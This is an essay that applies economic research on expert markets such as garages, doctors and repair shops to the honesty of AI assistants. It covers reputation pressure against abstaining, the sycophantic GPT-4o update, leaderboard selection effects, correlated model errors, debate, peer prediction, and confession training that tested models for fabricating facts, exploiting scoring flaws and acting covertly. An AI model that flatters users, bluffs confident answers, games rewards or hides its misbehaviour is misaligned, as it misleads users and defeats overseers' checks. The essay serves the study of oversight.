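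Wolitzky shows that this happens if the mechanic values the next customer at more than (u + w)/(2u + w) times the present one, where u is the gain from the right repair and w is the loss from the wrong one. Here that threshold is 75%. The proof assumes that drivers always hire a mechanic who has proved himself good. Without that assumption, the mechanic may get some customers, but his gains still shrink towards zero as he becomes more patient.

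Real garages have customers, so some of the assumptions must fail in practice. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) examines which ones matter. Reputation causes this harm only if customers are free to stay away and everything that would make them want to come sometimes looks like the work of a bad expert. A mechanic could avoid the harm by giving each early customer a gift of more than $50, enough to cover her expected loss, if a bad mechanic would never do so. Drivers would also keep coming if they thought it more than one-third likely that he always does the right repair, whatever the effect on his reputation. A small chance of such a mechanic helps only if bad mechanics are much rarer still. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses are also avoidable when customers, like the mechanic, consider the long term.

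Ely and colleagues show that letting drivers find out whether earlier cars ran after the repair doesn't solve the problem if the mechanic even very rarely misdiagnoses a car. A needed engine replacement can then still look unnecessary.

### Does "I don't know" look suspicious?

An assistant that says "I don't know" may be in the mechanic's position, because the right answer can also be what a weak assistant would say. Suppose a good assistant should abstain on 20% of questions and a weak one abstains on 60%. Each "I don't know" then triples the user's odds that the assistant is weak. A user who began with a 10% suspicion would raise it to 50% after two in a row. A confident answer halves the odds, even if it is wrong, when the user cannot check it.

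The effect of "I don't know" on an assistant's reputation depends on what the user believes about weak assistants. If she thinks that they bluff and abstain on only 5% of questions, hearing "I don't know" cuts the odds that this one is weak to a quarter of what they were. The same words can therefore hurt an assistant's reputation with one user and improve it with another. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment thought no worse of a search engine's competence when it hedged, but they were less willing to use it. This suggests a simpler problem, which is that people may avoid an assistant that expresses doubt because its answers are less useful to them, without drawing any conclusion about its ability.

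The market for assistants also seems unlikely to collapse like the mechanic's, since a guess is good enough for many of the designer's questions. If reputation discourages abstaining, she will probably keep using the assistant and get more guesses. This can happen without the model planning it, because a company that keeps the versions its users like best will select for guessing.

Surprising answers carry a similar risk. Wolitzky traces the idea to work by Scharfstein and Stein on financial advisers who want to look clever. Suppose everyone thinks asset A is 80% likely to be the better purchase. A clever adviser always knows which is better, and an ordinary one is right 60% of the time. If both report what they see, the clever adviser recommends B 20% of the time and the ordinary one 44% of the time. Recommending B therefore makes an adviser look ordinary, even when B is right, so she may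 recommend A even when she thinks B is better. Similarly, an assistant whose users mostly believe that non-compete clauses are void would look less capable if it correctly told them that theirs is enforceable.

### Experts who avoid looking things up

Consulting a source can also be the right thing to do and yet look suspicious. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) tests whether able experts refuse help in order to look able. In the first experiment, 300 people online played experts or clients in groups of six. Able experts diagnosed the client's problem correctly 75% of the time and less able ones 50% of the time, and clients could not tell them apart. After ten rounds, experts could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to 90% if they used it properly. Renting it added 10 coins to the client's bill,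 and clients could see who had done so.

Able experts were much less likely than the others to rent the algorithm. This difference disappeared when the same money bought a direct improvement in the expert's own skill. In a second experiment, it also disappeared when only one round remained and nobody had a future reputation to protect. The able experts who avoided the algorithm tended to be those who thought clients would see it as a sign of low ability.

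The payoffs suggest that able experts did clients little direct harm by avoiding the algorithm. A solved problem was worth 150 coins, and 40% of clients had a serious problem. If an able expert charged equal mark-ups and followed the diagnosis, the client's expected gain was 57 coins without the algorithm and 57.2 with it. With a less able expert, the algorithm raised the expected gain from 40 to 57.2. It mainly helped weaker experts catch up, so able experts had something to lose by using it. In work such as reading scans, where even the best experts make serious mistakes, avoiding an algorithm for the same reason could do much more harm.

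A lawyer might avoid AI for this reason, and an AI company might hesitate to let its assistant show that it needed a search to answer a basic question. The remedy is to show clients how accurate the expert is, so they no longer have to infer it from how the expert works.

### Garages with and without a reputation to protect

Henry Schneider tested whether the prospect of repeat business makes mechanics more honest. In *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), he describes taking his used Subaru to 40 garages after loosening a battery cable and draining some coolant. He told each garage that the car sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. Twenty-seven found the loose cable, and only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs the car did not need, such as replacing the battery or starter motor.

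A garage's reputation can survive bad work if customers don't notice it. The 29 garages that missed the coolant undertreated the car, but an ordinary owner would have driven away satisfied. If the engine overheated months later, she might not have connected it with the inspection.

In a study of 91 garage visits, undercover customers posed either as people who would need a garage again or as one-time visitors. According to Kerschbamer and colleagues, there was hardly any evidence that reputation affected what the mechanics did or charged. This makes it unlikely that the hope of repeat business solves most of the problem, but reputation could still have had some effect. If the visits were split evenly between the two roles, an experiment of this size would miss a fall in unnecessary repairs from 25% to 10% about half the time.

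Rasch and Waibel studied overcharging with data from the German Automobile Association, which regularly tests garages. Garages near a motorway, where many customers are only passing through, were more likely to bill for work they had not done. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that garages with more competitors nearby overcharged less often, and those in financial trouble more often. Competition may therefore reduce overcharging by giving customers somewhere else to go, but also increase it by pushing some garages into financial trouble.

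However, only about six of the 134 garages (4.5%) overcharged, so each of these patterns rests on very few offenders. Garages near motorways may also differ from others in ways besides their customers. The study concerns a fraud that the association's inspectors could detect, so it is weaker evidence about unnecessary repairs, which a garage can claim were honest mistakes.

### Why friendly repair shops charged less

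In the experiment on German computer repair shops, customers gained nothing by sharing their own diagnosis, but online ratings were more useful. In a second wave, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that shops with worse ratings charged more for the same repair.

Reviewers mostly wrote about whether the shop was friendly and whether the computer worked afterwards, and price mattered less. Customers can judge friendliness and whether the computer works, and both seem to go together with honesty, which customers cannot judge. An owner who cares about customers may be both pleasant and fair, or a well-run shop may be better at everything.

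The review site Yelp separates the reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable. Shops with better ratings in the recommended reviews tended to have lower prices, but those with better ratings in the other reviews tended to have higher prices, as one would expect if some dishonest shops had written their own praise.

Friendliness is a weaker clue to honesty in an AI assistant than in a repairer. A repairer has to be patient with each customer, which may come more easily to someone who cares about them. A company can train a model to be friendly without making it more honest. If it trains the model on users' ratings, it may reward friendliness directly, and high ratings could stop being a sign of honesty, as they were among repair shops. Filtering out fake reviews would not help, because the reviewers would be sincere.

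### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how this can happen. The company released an update to the model, which was then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

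The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. This account comes from the company itself and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is weaker evidence about cause than the shop experiments of Liang and colleagues.

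Reputation eventually worked in this case. Extreme flattery is easy to see, so users posted absurd examples of it, and the company reversed the update within days. If the model had instead become slightly more confident about employment law, users would have had no such examples to post.

More ratings would not reveal such a fault. Suppose 70% of users approve of a correct answer and 68% approve of a wrong one, because few notice the difference. A model that is right 60% of the time gets 69.2% approval, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 69.6%. The second model makes half as many mistakes, but the company would need about 200,000 ratings of each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference in approval. If only 40% of users approve of "I don't know", a third model that is right 60% of the time and abstains on the rest gets 58%. The company would detect that drop almost at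 once and could wrongly conclude that the third model is worse than the first, which gives wrong answers where the third abstains.

### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards turn users' preferences into a reputation that other people can see. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Hiding the names keeps a famous brand from influencing the vote, but the visitor still has to judge the answers herself.

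*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that the ranking also favoured a few large companies, which could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. A company can use this data to train its models for the kinds of questions that visitors ask.

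Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance typically shifts each version's score by 10 points, the best of 27 will score about 20 points too high. On the site's scale, that corresponds to winning 53% of votes against an equal opponent. This advantage is small, but the gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard is often smaller.

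The site's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors. They said that their policy on testing unreleased models was public, and that a company does not treat a rival unfairly by submitting more models. Earlier that month, they had tightened their rules after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was adapted to people's preferences and differed from the one it released. The standard ranking now also adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, so that a model gains less from long, polished replies.

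These changes make the contest between companies fairer but don't let voters check the answers. New votes after a model's release can remove the 20 points of luck, but not an advantage a company gained by picking the version whose unsupported answers sounded best, because the new voters will like those answers too.

Market share has the same limitation, among others. People may stay with an assistant because their employer pays for it or because it came with their phone. In the laboratory, when neither liability nor verifiability applied, competition between sellers brought in more buyers but did not make the market more efficient. A rival assistant can win customers by being faster, cheaper or more pleasant, because users can see these things, but it can win few by being right more often about questions they cannot check.

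### Testers who know the right answers

An independent tester can give an assistant a reputation for qualities that users cannot see. If a tester knows that a car needed a new engine, replacing the engine no longer counts against the mechanic, because good and bad mechanics differ only in how often they replace engines unnecessarily. Similarly, a tester with an answer key can credit an assistant for saying "I don't know" when it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

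In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of this kind called AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions. A correct answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstaining scores nothing, so under Kalai and colleagues' formula, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. When the test came out, only three of the models scored above zero, and the others gave more wrong answers than right ones.

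Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones can reverse a ranking. For example, a model that gets 55% of questions right and 40% wrong scores 15, while one that gets 45% right and 15% wrong scores 30. If only right answers counted, the first model would score ten points higher than the second.

There is still little evidence that honesty scores influence anyone. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in its overall index in January 2026, which gives companies that want a high ranking some reason to reduce confident errors. This does not establish that any company changed its training or that any customer chose a different model. Buyers in Erlei's experiment switched when they could see a seller's objective, which suggests that people will use such information if it is simple and appears when they are choosing. But users in Naveed and Fain's experiment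 were less satisfied with the more accurate assistant, so a good score may attract customers who then dislike what they get.

Services that offer many companies' models side by side could help show whether honesty scores affect which models customers choose, since their customers can switch easily. Researchers could look for occasions when a tester corrected or reweighted its honesty scores but the models had not changed. If models whose scores rose then gained customers relative to models whose scores stayed the same, the scores would be the likely cause. To learn whether laboratories respond to the scores by making their models more honest, researchers could test successive versions of a model on new questions that the tester had never published. If a laboratory had only trained its model for the published test, the model would improve on that test but not on the new questions.

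## Second opinions and advisers with no stake in the answer

Independent tests can measure how often an assistant is wrong about employment law, but they can't show whether it is wrong about the designer's own clause. To find that out, she needs to ask someone else. A second expert might expose the first one's mistake, and an adviser who gains nothing from the answer might have no reason to mislead her. Patients and car owners have long heard both suggestions, but economists have found that each works less well than it sounds.

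### Why more searching can go with more fraud

If customers trust experts to be honest, they won't pay for a second opinion, and experts can then lie safely. *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) describes this problem. When prices are fixed, second opinions, however cheap, cannot make such a market completely honest, because customers would have no reason to check if there were no fraud.

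*Insurance in a Market for Credence Goods* (Sülzle and Wambach, 2002) works out how much fraud remains. In its simplified version of Wolinsky's model, doctors charge fixed prices, always cure the patient, and can bill a minor treatment as a major one. A patient told she needs the major treatment can accept it or visit one more doctor, whose recommendation she then accepts. Doctors cannot tell whether a patient is on her first or second visit.

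Take a minor treatment that costs the doctor $200 and sells for $600, and a major one that costs him $1,200 and sells for the same amount. Honesty about a minor problem earns him $400, while exaggerating it earns $1,000 if the patient accepts. A quarter of patients have a major problem. Insurance pays half of every bill, and a second visit costs the patient $90 in time and trouble. The model then has three equilibria, meaning states in which neither doctors nor patients gain by changing what they do:

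| Equilibrium | Minor problems that doctors exaggerate | Patients who seek a second opinion after an expensive first one | Patients with minor problems who end up overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fraud | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Low fraud | 20% | 68% | 9% |
| High fraud | 50% | 86% | 29% |

Under full fraud, a second visit is pointless because the next doctor will say the same thing. In the other two equilibria, patients are undecided about a second visit. The visit saves them $300 if the second doctor recommends the minor treatment, so it is worth $90 when the chance of that is 30%. Two levels of fraud produce this 30% chance. When doctors exaggerate 20% of minor problems, an expensive recommendation is false 37.5% of the time, and the second doctor corrects 80% of the false ones. When they exaggerate 50%, an expensive recommendation is false 60% of the time, but the second doctor corrects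 only half of the false ones.

Doctors must also be undecided about whether to exaggerate, which requires patients to accept an exaggerated diagnosis exactly 40% of the time. Patients on their second visit accept any diagnosis. They make up 12% of visits by patients with minor problems in the low-fraud equilibrium and 30% in the high-fraud one, so first-time patients have to refuse more often in the high-fraud equilibrium to keep the overall acceptance rate at 40%.

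If insurance instead pays only 40% of the bill, patients have more to gain from checking. In the low-fraud equilibrium, doctors become more honest, exaggerating 14% of minor problems, and patients search slightly less. But in the high-fraud equilibrium, doctors exaggerate 61% of minor problems and patients seek a second opinion 95% of the time. The full-fraud equilibrium does not change. A high rate of second opinions can therefore be a sign of a dishonest market, even though second opinions can also make doctors more honest.

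The designer can ask a second assistant at almost no cost. In the low-fraud equilibrium, this would bring fraud close to zero. But the full-fraud equilibrium would persist, because a second assistant that bluffs as readily as the first would not expose the first one's fraud.

### What second opinions did in experiments

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, tested a laboratory market with both liability and verifiability, in which experts earned more from the expensive treatment. Letting customers pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. Lowering the cost of searching led customers to seek more second opinions but did not reduce overtreatment any further. The market became more efficient only when searching was cheap, because otherwise the cost of the extra visits used up the savings.

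In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) had customers tell real computer repair shops about another expert's opinion. This neither raised the rate of successful repairs nor lowered the average price. In India, life insurance agents gave no better advice overall to customers who mentioned an earlier recommendation, although when that recommendation was poor, the agents suggested something better. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that these agents may simply have suggested something different from what the customer had already turned down.

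Telling an expert about another opinion may change his behaviour, but a customer who quietly compares two opinions can choose the better one even if neither expert behaves differently. The designer should ask the second assistant without showing it the first answer, especially because training can teach assistants to agree with their users.

Easy comparison can also give experts a reason to keep customers ignorant. When minor repairs subsidize major ones, a customer who learns that her problem is minor can take the diagnosis to a cheaper specialist. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Alger and Salanié in which experts prevent this by recommending the expensive repair to everyone.

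Better diagnosis does not necessarily help either. *Second opinions and diagnostic uncertainty in expert markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) considers experts who sometimes fail to recognize a minor problem. If experts become better at recognizing it, they may lie more often, which can cancel the improvement, while customers search as much as before. Customers react to how often an expensive recommendation is wrong, so experts who make fewer honest errors can lie more often without causing customers to search more.

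### Customers who also search for someone they like

People change doctors for reasons besides suspicion, such as a cold manner or an inconvenient location. *Search in Credence Goods Markets* (Liu and Moriya, 2025) shows that this kind of searching can solve Wolinsky's puzzle. Some customers keep looking for an expert who suits them better even when every expert is honest, so they would discover by accident if the first expert had exaggerated. An honest equilibrium therefore exists if search costs are low and lying is not too profitable compared with honest work.

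The same reasoning implies that better matching can increase fraud. For example, an expert's fit might be worth anything from $0 to $100 to a customer, with every value equally likely, and another visit might cost her $2. With many experts to choose from, she does best to keep looking until she finds a fit worth at least $80, so she leaves the first expert 80% of the time. If a booking platform removes every expert whose fit is worth less than $50, her standard rises to about $86, but she leaves the first expert only 72% of the time. She is therefore less likely to catch an expert lying, even though she is happier with the experts she sees.

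A user who tries a second assistant because the first was too chatty may discover that the two disagree about her contract. An assistant that adapts its tone to each user removes this reason to try another.

### Advisers who do not sell the repair

A garage that does not fit engines has nothing to gain by telling a driver she needs a new one. Wolinsky showed that markets may respond to fraud with this kind of specialization, as with the garage that offered only oil and sent engine cases elsewhere. With the doctors' costs above, an uninsured patient who goes straight to a doctor offering both treatments expects to pay $1,290, including her trouble, because he will always charge for the major one. If she first visits a doctor who does only minor treatments, and both doctors charge prices equal to their costs, she pays about $563 on average. This works because the minor-only doctor is liable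 for curing the patients he keeps. Without that liability, he might give everyone the minor treatment instead of referring those who need the major one.

In 1973, Darby and Karni suggested separating diagnosis from treatment entirely, with a different person providing each. This suits drugs, which a doctor can prescribe and a pharmacist can sell, but not jobs like transmission repairs, where diagnosing the fault already involves doing much of the repair.

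Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017), in *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, tested the effect of separating diagnosis from treatment in a laboratory experiment. In one condition the same physician diagnosed and treated the patient, and in another a different physician gave the diagnosis for free. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, separation reduced overtreatment by 26%, increased undertreatment by 19%, and raised efficiency by a statistically insignificant 5%. They do not specify whether these figures are percentages or percentage points. When the two physicians could set their own prices, efficiency fell because the combined price often exceeded what the treatment was worth to patients, who then stayed away.

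The rise in undertreatment is not surprising, because an adviser with no stake in the answer has no reason to exaggerate but also no financial reason to get it right. A mechanic who earns the same mark-up on every repair is in much the same position. Doctors who earn nothing from drug sales still prescribe unnecessary drugs, perhaps out of habit or to satisfy the patient.

A general AI assistant seems to be a separate adviser, since it doesn't handle lawsuits or charge by the hour for legal advice. That would change if a law firm paid the assistant's company for referrals. Financial advisers often work on such commissions, and disclosing them does not reliably prevent biased advice. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite work by Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) suggesting that disclosure can make advice more biased and clients less likely to reject it.

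### Paying for the diagnosis separately

An expert can be rewarded for a good diagnosis only if someone can detect a bad one. Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, explain why their guarantee of a free second treatment works less well when delay hurts the customer. With a single expert, motivating careful diagnosis then conflicts with getting the customer to report honestly. The expert should lose a lot of money after a failure, so that he puts effort into a diagnosis that the customer cannot observe. But if the customer pays less after a failure, she will report one whether or not it happened.

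Separate payments resolve the conflict. Here is one such contract, using the earlier values of 10 for a solved problem and costs of 2 and 6 for the treatments, and counting anything that happens after the delay at 80% of its value:

| What happens | Diagnostician receives | Provider receives | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment at once | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Cheap treatment works | 7 | 2 | 9 |
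| Cheap treatment fails, expensive one follows | 0.2 | 8.8 | 9 |

The customer always pays 9, so she gains nothing by inventing a failure. The diagnostician receives the most when the cheap treatment works and almost nothing when it fails. If half of all problems are serious, and a proper diagnosis costs him 0.5 and is right 90% of the time, he earns about 4.2 by diagnosing properly. He would earn 3 by always prescribing the expensive treatment and 3.6 by always prescribing the cheap one.

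Bester and Dahm prove that payments of this kind achieve the best possible outcome whenever separation costs nothing. They assume that the two experts cannot make secret deals. Otherwise the provider, who earns 2 after costs from a failure in the table, would be willing to pay the diagnostician to prescribe the cheap treatment to customers for whom it will fail. The contract also relies on the customer to notice a failure, which the designer cannot do.

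### When two answers match

A customer who cannot recognize a good answer may still see that two answers agree. In a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, experts can skip the work of diagnosis and guess. The model has so many possible treatments that two guesses never match, so a customer who hears the same recommendation twice knows that both experts diagnosed the problem. Agarwal and colleagues (2019) tested a simplified version in the laboratory. The chance to get a second opinion led to more trade and more correct treatments, and cheaper searching made the market more efficient in this experiment.

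This reasoning fails when experts make the same guesses. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them can give the same wrong answer without either having looked anything up. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard's data, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random wrong choices would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

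Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts any reader, but the user gets the same false reassurance either way. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. AI judges in their tests favoured models that resembled them, so using a second model as a judge does not remove the problem. Developers have since replaced these models, but the trend towards more similar mistakes gives no reason to expect their successors to err more independently.

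A made-up example shows how much shared error matters. Two assistants each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions about non-compete clauses correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and their shared answer is right 94% of the time. In a second case, 10% of the questions mislead every assistant, perhaps because a recent ruling is missing from all their training data, and the remaining errors are independent. Each assistant is still right 80% of the time, but their shared answer is right only 86% of the time. The second assistant contradicts 44% of the first one's errors, compared with 80% if all errors were independent.

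Asking more assistants helps, but the shared blind spot prevents the majority from being right more than 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority of a large enough group would almost always be right.

Disagreement between two assistants is still useful. If they contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, so the designer knows to consult a lawyer. Their agreement is more reliable when the second assistant uses different evidence, for example by reading the current statute, than when it is merely a different brand.

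### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Unlike an adviser with no stake, each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The three researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

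Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models could read a story, and a judge who could not read it had to choose between two answers to a question about it. After the models debated, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so a judge could check part of the evidence.

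Zachary Kenton and colleagues found more mixed results that year when they extended debate to other tasks. Debate helped weaker model judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but on other tasks it was less consistently better than letting the judges answer alone.

One debater would argue that the non-compete clause is void and the other that it is enforceable. This could bring out an exception that a single assistant had left out, but not a ruling that neither debater had heard of. The judge may also be unable to tell a strong legal argument from a weak one, in which case the better speaker would win.

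### Scoring an answer by what other answers turn out to be

Another approach is meant to reward honest answers without a judge who knows the truth. Simply rewarding two models for agreeing encourages both to give the most common answer. Suppose a model concludes that a clause is enforceable. Enforceable clauses of this kind are unusual, so it estimates only a 40% chance that a second model will agree. If rewarded for agreement, it would call the clause void, because that gives it a 60% chance of matching.

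Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, corrects for this. It treats each model's answer as a forecast of the other model's answer and scores the forecast. For example, a model that finds a clause enforceable might expect the other to agree 40% of the time, while a model that finds it void might expect the other to call it enforceable 10% of the time. The answer "enforceable" then counts as a 40% forecast that the other model will say "enforceable", and "void" counts as a 10% forecast. If a model finds the clause enforceable, its expected Brier score is 0.24 for saying so and 0.33 for answering "void". Lower scores are better, so the model does better by answering honestly, even though the other model will probably disagree.

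Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen applied a related method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). They used a peer-prediction reward to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that others had trained to deceive. This restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even though the model that computed the reward was about sixty times smaller, too small to judge the answers directly.

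Peer prediction rewards anything that makes answers predict one another, so a misconception that all the models share works as well as the truth. If every model has learned that non-compete clauses are void, a model that calls the designer's clause void will score as honest, and in a sense it is, because it is reporting what it learned.

### Rewarding an admission separately from the answer

A second opinion cannot supply some information about an answer, such as whether the model that wrote it looked up the law. That model could disclose this, but admitting a shortcut usually lowers its score. In the earlier bluffing example, a confident guess about the clause scored 0.86 on average, while admitting ignorance scored 0.6.

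In 2025, OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, removed this penalty. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, which is a report on which instructions it had to follow, whether it followed them, and where it was unsure. Another model judges how honest the confession is, and that judgement determines the reward for the confession but doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The model can keep its 0.86 for the guess and increase its total reward by admitting that it guessed.

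Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to get it to invent facts, ignore instructions, exploit flaws in the scoring or act covertly. It often confessed when it misbehaved, and training improved this modestly. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often it misbehaved and how often it confessed, so a model that misbehaved in 20% of cases and concealed 22% of those would score the same as one that misbehaved in 4.4% and concealed them all.

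The method depends on the assumption that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. This is plausible for a serious breach that the judge can see in the record, but less plausible for a subtle one. The model also cannot confess an error it hasn't detected. The training is not designed to stop the misbehaviour, so it doesn't help a user who sees only the answer.

The arrangement resembles Bester and Dahm's contract, since both reward the work and the report on its quality separately. It avoids the cost of a second expert, because the confessing model already has the information about what it did. But one model fills both roles, and Bester and Dahm's result depends on preventing the diagnostician and the provider from colluding. A company could also accidentally link the two rewards again. If it used confessions to decide which answers to penalize in later training,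 admitting a shortcut would again lower the model's reward, which would encourage the model to conceal it.

Confessions suit the designer better than most second opinions because a judge with the model's search log can score an admission such as "I did not check which state's law governs this contract", while any judge would find it hard to score the claim that her clause is void. The admission helps her only if she sees it, so the company would have to show it to her next to an answer that sounds certain.
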